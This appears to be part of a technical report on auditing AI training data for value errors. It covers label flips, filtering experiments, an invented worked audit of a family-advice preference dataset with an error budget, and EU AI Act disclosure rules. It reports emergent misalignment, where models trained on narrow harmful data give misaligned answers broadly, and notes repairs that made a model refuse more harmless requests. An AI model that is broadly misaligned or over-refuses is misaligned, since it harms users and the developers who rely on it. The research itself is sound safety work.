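The 30,000 pairs that caused most of the damage are only 8 percent of the dataset. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o graded the responses, and it seems to have scored them higher for following instructions than for staying within the limits a safety policy would set.

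Training on reversed labels teaches refusal directly, so swapping would reduce compliance even if every original label had been right. Its larger effect therefore doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. Some of the highest-ranked prompts asked for crude comedy or mockery of public figures, and developers' policies might differ on whether to allow these. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, and both repairs of the 30,000 pairs made the model refuse a few more harmless requests.

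The three percentages also aren't a fair comparison of the components. If all 20 generators had contributed equally, removing four would discard about 37 percent of the pairs, since a pair is kept only when neither response came from one of the four. The researchers also tried several ways of choosing the four generators, and 84 percent is the best result.

### When removing the suspect examples changes nothing

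In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 instruction examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that seemed most responsible and trained the model again. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing random examples.

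Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data didn't make the model produce such phrases less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training answers didn't reduce the model's use of bold text. Several behaviours appeared when the model was trained only on programming problems.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned these habits before SFT, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring out the whole character. Their runs were small, with a LoRA adapter and 1 percent of the original SFT data, so full training might behave differently. Still, their results explain why the successful repairs (the OLMo 2 repair, the safeguards repair in Dolci and the relabelling of LMArena's votes) all concern refusal. There is much less evidence that an auditor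 can repair a dataset's influence on, say, how a model weighs independence against safety.

### Random errors and bad examples

Experiments with planted errors show how the amount of error affects the trained model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on preference data with random label flips and compared them with a model trained on the original labels, where a score of 50 means the two are equally good. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9 with 10 percent of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30 percent. A version of DPO that gives less weight to suspect labels scored 53.4 and 55.1 at the same rates, so this weighting can compensate for a large amount of random error.

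*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data in which some or all of the labels were random. The average RewardBench score was 0.80 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.76 with half random, and 0.53, close to guessing, with all of them random. Safety scores fell less than scores for reasoning and difficult chat, perhaps because safe and unsafe responses are easier to tell apart.

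These studies measured general quality, not values, but random label flips should seldom reverse a value. They shrink the majority but overturn it only if more than half the labels flip. Real errors are rarely this random, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flips that depend on features of the pair, such as the lengths of the responses.

Harmful answers about one narrow subject in instruction data can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and co-authors reported it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. In the Olmo value study, Llama models trained separately on bad financial, medical or sports advice ended up with similar value rankings.

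Rosser and Lee used the effect to check their methods. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the 12,000 examples in different ways. The model answered eight questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
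| No removal | 6,000 of 12,000 (50%) | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 of 6,000 (50%) | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence scores | 1,751 of 6,000 (29%) | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 of 6,000 (32%) | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 1,417 of 6,000 (24%) | 2.7% |
| AI judge reading each example | 163 of 6,000 (3%) | 0.0% |

Misalignment fell sharply once bad examples made up less than about a third of the data. However, the gradient-based method left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation method but led to twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may be more harmful than others, or the gap may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. The AI judge, which only read the examples, worked best, so bad advice of this kind is easy to find by reading the data.

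### Ranking the error sources

The table ranks the error sources by how much they are likely to change the values a model learns and how far that change is likely to spread beyond the original topic. "Strong" evidence means controlled training experiments in more than one study agree, "moderate" means one such study exists, and "weak" means a single case or a comparison without a proper control.

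| Rank | Error source | Size of effect | Spread | Detection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful answers in instruction data | Large: 19% misaligned answers when half the data are bad | Very wide | Easy, by reading a sample | Strong |
| 2 | Labels that lean one way | Large: swapping 8% of pairs removes 78% of a harmful behaviour | Wide within the same kind of request | Moderate: compare chosen and rejected responses by topic | Strong, mostly for refusal |
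| 3 | A generator's usual stance in instruction data | Large: up to 0.38 in stance probability on immigration | Wide, across many topics | Easy, by sorting answers by stance | Moderate |
| 4 | Pairs that don't differ on a value | Large, but as a missing effect: DPO shifts of 0.02 instead of 0.53 | Limited to that value | Easy, before anyone labels the pairs | Strong |
| 5 | Faulty rewards, filters and reused outputs | Possibly large | Wide in the creature-word case | Easy with raw files, hard without them | Weak |
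| 6 | Hidden traits from a related generator | Large for closely matched models, usually small otherwise | Unpredictable | Hard | Strong |
| 7 | Unrepresentative judges and discarded disagreement | Small to moderate: 3 to 5 points between groups of judges | Little known | Easy if the developer kept records | Moderate |
| 8 | Faults confined to rare prompts | Small overall, large on those prompts | Narrow | Hard with general tests | Weak |
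| 9 | Random label errors | Moderate for quality, with little push in any direction | Little | Easy, by repeating labels | Strong for quality, weak for values |

The order is a judgement, because the studies measure outcomes that have no common scale, such as the percentage of harmful answers and the change in stance probability. It also depends on the developer's plans. A developer who only runs DPO on an existing chat model can skip the rows on instruction data, which puts biased labels first. For the family-advice dataset, the generator's usual stance might rank above harmful answers, because an AI judge can cheaply remove nearly all of the harmful ones.

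Spread is the least studied of the columns. *May research note* proposes a way to measure it in OLMo 2. If *a* is the rate at which a model puts some value first, the effect of training on another value is

$$M = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{1 - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a model puts a relative's independence first 40 percent of the time, and training on gentleness raises that to 55 percent. *M* is then 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap between 40 and 100 percent. After repairing a fault, a developer could calculate *M* for every value in the target to see whether the repair changed anything else.

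None of these studies compares all the components on one outcome. The OLMo 2 experiment compares three repairs, but only for one harmful behaviour and with different amounts of data removed. A full comparison would start from a trusted dataset, plant each fault in the same 5 percent of rows in its own copy, and test every resulting model the same way. Training three models on each of nine faulty copies and three on a clean copy would take 30 runs. Testing every pair of faults, to see which amplify or cancel each other, would take another 108.

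## A worked audit with an error budget

The dataset in this audit and all its figures are invented. A developer wants to release 100,000 preference pairs of family advice, on questions such as what to do about an 81-year-old father who refuses to stop driving. Generator model A wrote both responses in 50,000 pairs, model B in 30,000 and model C in 20,000. One AI judge, fine-tuned from the same base model as C, chose the preferred response in every pair.

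Under the written target, at least 20 percent of the prompts should be "conflict" prompts, which set a relative's wishes against somebody's safety. A chosen response must weigh both interests, state the rules correctly, mention danger to other people where the safety policy requires it, and leave the decision to the user. The written policy is authoritative, so trained experts can grade against it. They have 200 hours in total and need six minutes to grade a pair fully.

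### The order of work

The auditor and the developer agree on the stopping rules before seeing any results, because it is tempting to lower a threshold after a dataset misses it. The checks that take the least effort come first, since expert grades would be wasted on a file that a script had scrambled.

| Step | Expert hours | Decision | Evidence that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss the target and grade 20 practice pairs | 10 | What counts as a pass | Experts disagree on pairs that the target plainly settles |
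| Count the rows at each stage | 0 | Which losses to investigate | Missing raw files, or fewer than 20% conflict prompts |
| Compare the two responses in 400 conflict pairs | 10 | Which contrasts to add | No contrast at all on a point in the target |
| Grade 1,000 random pairs | 100 | Whether the pairs are good enough | Pass rate below 70%, or dangerous advice in any chosen response |
| Have other experts regrade 200 of them | 20 | Whether to trust the grades | One group is clearly stricter |
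| Train small models on repaired data | 10 | What to repair first | Training on the pairs makes a model worse |
| Grade 500 new pairs after the repair | 50 | Release or repair again | Pass rate still below 70% |

The row counts already stop the release:

| Stage | Rows left | Conflict prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the generators | 125,000 | 25,000 | 20.0% |
| Both responses usable | 118,000 | 22,000 | 18.6% |
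| Judge's verdict read correctly | 117,000 | 21,800 | 18.6% |
| Ties dropped | 108,000 | 18,000 | 16.7% |
| Low-scoring pairs filtered out | 100,000 | 14,000 | 14.0% |

The developer started with enough conflict prompts but lost 44 percent of them, compared with 14 percent of the other prompts. Refusals and dropped ties account for 6,800 of the 11,000 lost conflict prompts, and the parser and the score filter account for the other 4,200. The auditor continues anyway, because the developer needs to know about the other faults before deciding what to repair.

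### Correcting the judge with 1,000 expert grades

The experts can grade only 1 percent of the pairs, but the AI judge can grade them all. In a new run, the judge passes a pair if the chosen response meets every condition in the target and is the better of the two. It passes 62 percent of the dataset, which is probably too high because the judge is checking its own labels.

The experts grade a random audit sample of 1,000 pairs without seeing the judge's grades. They pass 54 percent, while the judge passes 61 percent of the same pairs. The judge is therefore 7 points too generous on the sample, and the auditor subtracts those 7 points from its overall figure:

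$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s}(E_i - J_i) = 0.62 + (0.54 - 0.61) = 0.55$$

Here *J<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge passes pair *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *E<sub>i</sub>* is defined the same way for the experts, *s* is the audit sample, *N* is 100,000 and *n* is 1,000. The estimated pass rate is 55 percent.

Its precision depends on how much the difference *E<sub>i</sub>* − *J<sub>i</sub>* varies from pair to pair. The experts and the judge disagree on 21 percent of the sample: the judge alone passes 14 percent, and the experts alone pass 7 percent. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the average squared difference is 0.21, and the standard error is

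$$\sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000}\right) \times \frac{0.21 - 0.07^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

That is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. The expert grades alone would give 54 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The judge's 100,000 grades therefore add only about as much precision as 210 more expert grades, which would take experts 21 hours.

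Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. They call the design two-phase sampling, which takes a cheap measurement on a large first sample and an expensive one on a smaller second sample. Machine-learning researchers introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average the PPI formula is identical to one that Cassel and co-authors published in 1976. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

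A refinement, known as PPI++ in machine learning and the generalized regression estimator in survey statistics, trusts the judge only as far as its grades track the experts' grades:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = 0.54 + \lambda\,(0.62 - 0.61), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(E, J)}{\text{Var}(J)} = \frac{0.141}{0.238} \approx 0.59$$

This gives 54.6 percent with a standard error of 1.3 points, and the judge's grades now add as much precision as about 500 extra expert grades would. The refinement matters more with a worse judge. If the judge and the experts disagreed on more than about 25 percent of pairs, the simple version would be less precise than using the expert grades alone.

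### When the correction fails

Mozer describes the method as valid however inaccurate the predictions are, but this depends on how the auditor chose the expert sample and on what the experts measured. The corrected estimates for each generator show how a bad sample would cause trouble:

| Generator | Judge, all pairs | Judge, audit sample | Experts, audit sample | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
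| A | 60% | 59% | 56% | 57% ± 4 |
| B | 62% | 61% | 56% | 57% ± 5 |
| C | 67% | 66% | 46% | 47% ± 7 |
| All | 62% | 61% | 54% | 55% ± 3 |

The judge overrates C, a related model, by 20 points. If the auditor had drawn the 1,000 pairs before C's responses arrived, the average correction would be just under 4 points, and the audit would report a pass rate of 58 percent with the same margin of 3 points. The calculation would not reveal the mistake. Letting experts skip long pairs can cause the same kind of error.

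Using a single correction for the whole dataset is also unsafe when comparing parts of it. Subtracting 7 points from each generator's score would give 53 percent for A and 60 percent for C, making C look like the best generator when it is the worst. Mozer shows that the bias in such a comparison equals the difference between the two groups' average prediction errors, here 17 points, and that more expert grades don't reduce it. Correcting each group separately removes it. Mozer also warns that companies update their models without notice, so the auditor should use one fixed version of the judge for all grading.

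Experts who apply a standard other than the target cause an error that is just as hard to see. If they fail answers for not recommending a doctor, which the target doesn't require, their pass rate might drop by 5 points. The estimate would then drop to 50 percent, still with a margin of about 3 points. To guard against this, the experts first grade 20 practice pairs, and a second group regrades 200 pairs. The two groups disagree on 24 of the 200, 13 in one direction and 11 in the other, so their pass rates differ by 1 point, with a margin of about 5. A large difference between the groups is therefore unlikely, but both could still have misread the target in the same way.

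The 55 percent is well below the 70 percent threshold. The experts found no dangerous advice in the 1,000 chosen responses, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of the dataset, or 300 pairs, could still contain some.

### The error budget

An error budget lists the estimated size, direction and uncertainty of each error component, along with the cost of fixing it. The last column here shows the results of a small retraining test.

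For that test, the developer draws 10,000 random pairs from each repaired version of the dataset, so that all versions are the same size. Only those pairs need repairing at this stage. The developer trains a small model on each version three times, with different random seeds, and asks every model the same 500 new family questions. An AI judge unrelated to the generators grades the answers, and experts recheck 50 answers from each of the two leading versions. The model met the target on 47 percent of questions before training and on 52 percent after training on the unrepaired pairs. Scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so changes smaller than about 2.4 points could be due to chance.

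| Component and fault | Estimated size | Uncertainty | Direction | Cost of repair | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: instructions ask for the "more helpful" response | New wording changes 9% of labels | ±1.3 points | Toward soothing responses | $1,000 | +4.0 |
| Coverage: few contrasts on involving an outside authority | Responses differ in 8% of conflict pairs | ±2.7 points | Little to learn from on this point | $4,000 and 20 expert hours | +3.0 |
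| Sampling: limited number of pairs | 0.3 points on an overall share | More if each generator's pairs are alike | None | $10,000 to double the pairs | +0.5 |
| Nonresponse: refusals and ties | 6,800 conflict prompts lost | Small, if topic sorting is accurate | Fewer contested questions | $2,000 | +1.5 |
| Measurement: chosen response breaks the target | 31% of pairs | ±2.9 points | Mostly omits danger to others | $15,000 and 40 expert hours | +2.0 |
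| Measurement: label picks the worse response | 24% of pairs | ±2.6 points | Two-thirds favour the gentler response | $1,000 for a new judge | +5.0 |
| Processing: parser and score filter | 4,200 conflict prompts lost | Small, if topic sorting is accurate | Fewer contested questions | One day of programming | −1.0 |

The size column can't be summed because it mixes percentages of labels with numbers of prompts. Even the two measurement rows, which share a unit, overlap. They total 55 percent of pairs, but the experts failed only 46 percent of the sample because 9 percent had both faults. Some of the wrong labels also appear in the validity row, since the poorly worded instructions caused them.

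The test scores share a unit throughout, but repairs can duplicate or depend on one another. To find out, the developer trains on two combinations:

| Combination | Sum of separate changes | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| New wording and new judge | +9.0 | +5.4 |
| New judge and no score filter | +4.0 | +8.5 |

A new judge corrects many of the labels that new wording would have corrected, so doing both adds little. Removing the filter alone may even hurt, because it restores thousands of conflict pairs with labels from a judge that leans toward the gentler response. Those pairs become useful after the judge is replaced. The difference between each combined effect and the sum of the separate effects is calculated from four versions of the data, so it has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Both differences are only slightly larger than that.

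The developer should therefore replace the judge first. This repair has the largest measured gain of those tested separately, costs $1,000 and needs no expert hours beyond those already planned. The gain from new wording differs from it by less than the margin of error, but the combined test suggests that new wording would add little once the new judge is in place. Rewriting the faulty responses addresses the largest percentage in the table, but it costs fifteen times as much as replacing the judge and would use most of the remaining 50 expert hours. Its effect on the model is also small, plausibly because preference optimization can learn from the difference between two mediocre responses.

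The developer can use the ranking of error sources by their effect on trained values to choose which repairs to test, but should decide between those repairs using its own retraining results. A safety fault is an exception. If the experts had found dangerous advice, the developer would have to remove it even if the average score didn't change.

Better labels may not be enough to pass the audit. Of the sampled pairs, 46 percent failed, including 15 percent of the sample that had only a wrong label and another 9 percent that had both a wrong label and a faulty chosen response. Perfect labels would raise the estimated pass rate from 55 percent to between 70 and 79 percent. If a new judge corrected only half of the wrong labels, the dataset would stay below the threshold and the developer would have to repair responses too.

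The existing 1,000 expert grades can help choose the new judge, but they shouldn't also be used to measure the result. If the developer tries twenty judges and keeps the one that best matches those grades, part of that judge's agreement with them will be luck. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* studies a similar dependence, in which the predictor learns from some of the labels later used to correct it. One solution, called Cross-PPI, splits the labelled data so that each prediction comes from a model that didn't see that item's label. This audit uses a simpler solution, which is to grade 500 new pairs.

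Mozer recommends dividing expert grades among groups by Neyman allocation, a survey method that makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its prediction errors. If the new judge's errors varied as the old one's did, the 500 pairs would include 235 from A, 150 from B and 115 from C. This is close to the 250, 150 and 100 that allocation by size alone would give, so Neyman allocation would save little here.

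Allocation can reduce error more in other settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used a pilot of 30 questions to plan a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. At larger budgets, spreading model calls across questions and wordings roughly halved the error compared with using every available question in one wording.

### What the audit report should contain

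The report should open with the decision and the figures behind it: the release is on hold because an estimated 55 percent of pairs pass, plus or minus 3 points, when the threshold was 70, and because only 14 percent of prompts are conflict prompts. The error budget and the chosen repair follow. Another auditor also needs a minimum record to check these results:

- **Target:** the full text, its date, the grading guide and the stopping rules.
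- **Generators:** exact versions, known ancestry, instructions, settings and the number of pairs from each.
- **Prompts:** their sources, any templates, and the complete prompts where privacy permits.
- **Judge:** exact version, full instructions, the order of the responses and the script that read its verdicts.
- **Exclusions:** every rule and threshold, with the discarded rows kept in a separate file.
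- **Counts:** rows before and after each step, by topic and generator.
- **Expert sample:** how the auditor drew it, who graded it, and every grade.

Eckman and colleagues ask anyone who collects labels to disclose similar information, including their instructions, examples, test questions and details about the labellers. They point to the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, whose members have disclosed their survey methods since 2014. Polling firms that belong to it have been more accurate than others, but this may be because careful firms are more willing to join rather than because disclosure improves polls.

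Dataset makers already have a standard form to start from. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and co-authors, lists questions about a machine-learning dataset, following the stages of making it. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, by Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023), combines it with TED-On, the error framework for digital traces. TES-D sorts the relevant datasheet questions by the error each could reveal and adds questions for errors that datasheets had missed. It has 42 questions in five groups and comes with a diagram to fill in, a manual and a completed example.

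Sorting the questions by type of error makes the answers easier to use. A datasheet lists annotators as background information, while TES-D puts the question of who they were under measurement error, next to questions about how the makers combined and validated the labels. Its question about excluded material comes under "trace reduction error", where the developer in this audit would have had to explain the score filter.

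Fröhling and colleagues designed TES-D for data from online platforms, so an auditor of synthetic data has to adapt it. Questions about how a platform shapes what people write can become questions about the generators' instructions and settings. TES-D has no question about whether two responses differ enough for a label to be informative. Most answers are descriptions, so the sheet can record that a filter removed contested questions without estimating how much this changed the dataset or the model. The error budget supplies those estimates. Fröhling and colleagues were still planning to survey people before and after they used the sheet, so its effect on data quality was unknown.

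### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record, but only from providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Most developers who fine-tune a model on 100,000 pairs would use far less. A company that exceeds the threshold has to report only the data it used for the modification.

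*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the law, requires providers to publish a summary of training content and to keep technical documentation that authorities can request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, and has a section on synthetic data that explicitly includes AI feedback. The minimum contents of the technical documentation are in Annex XI of the law, which appears in *AI Act Documents*. Neither requires the full record:

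| Item in the audit record | Public summary | Documentation for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Names of models on the market, general information about others | Type and provenance of the data |
| Prompts | General description of sources | How the provider obtained and selected the data |
| AI judge | Probably its name, as a source of AI feedback, but not its instructions | No explicit mention of judge instructions |
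| Exclusions | Measures against illegal content, but not other data selection | Curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering |
| Counts | Total training data in very broad ranges | Number of data points, but not explicitly at each step |
| Error estimates | Not required | Methods for detecting bias, where applicable |

Under the notice, providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data sources. For text, they choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. At about 1,000 tokens per pair, the family-advice dataset has 100 million tokens, too few to notice in most such totals. If another organization had published the dataset, a provider might not have to name it, because the template requires names only for public datasets that make up more than 3 percent of the public data of that type. For human-labelled data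 that the provider commissioned, a narrative description is enough.

The summary has been required for new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that the most prominent problem was a lack of available summaries. Providers who want to publish more than the minimum can use the template's optional comment fields, for example to link to a full audit.
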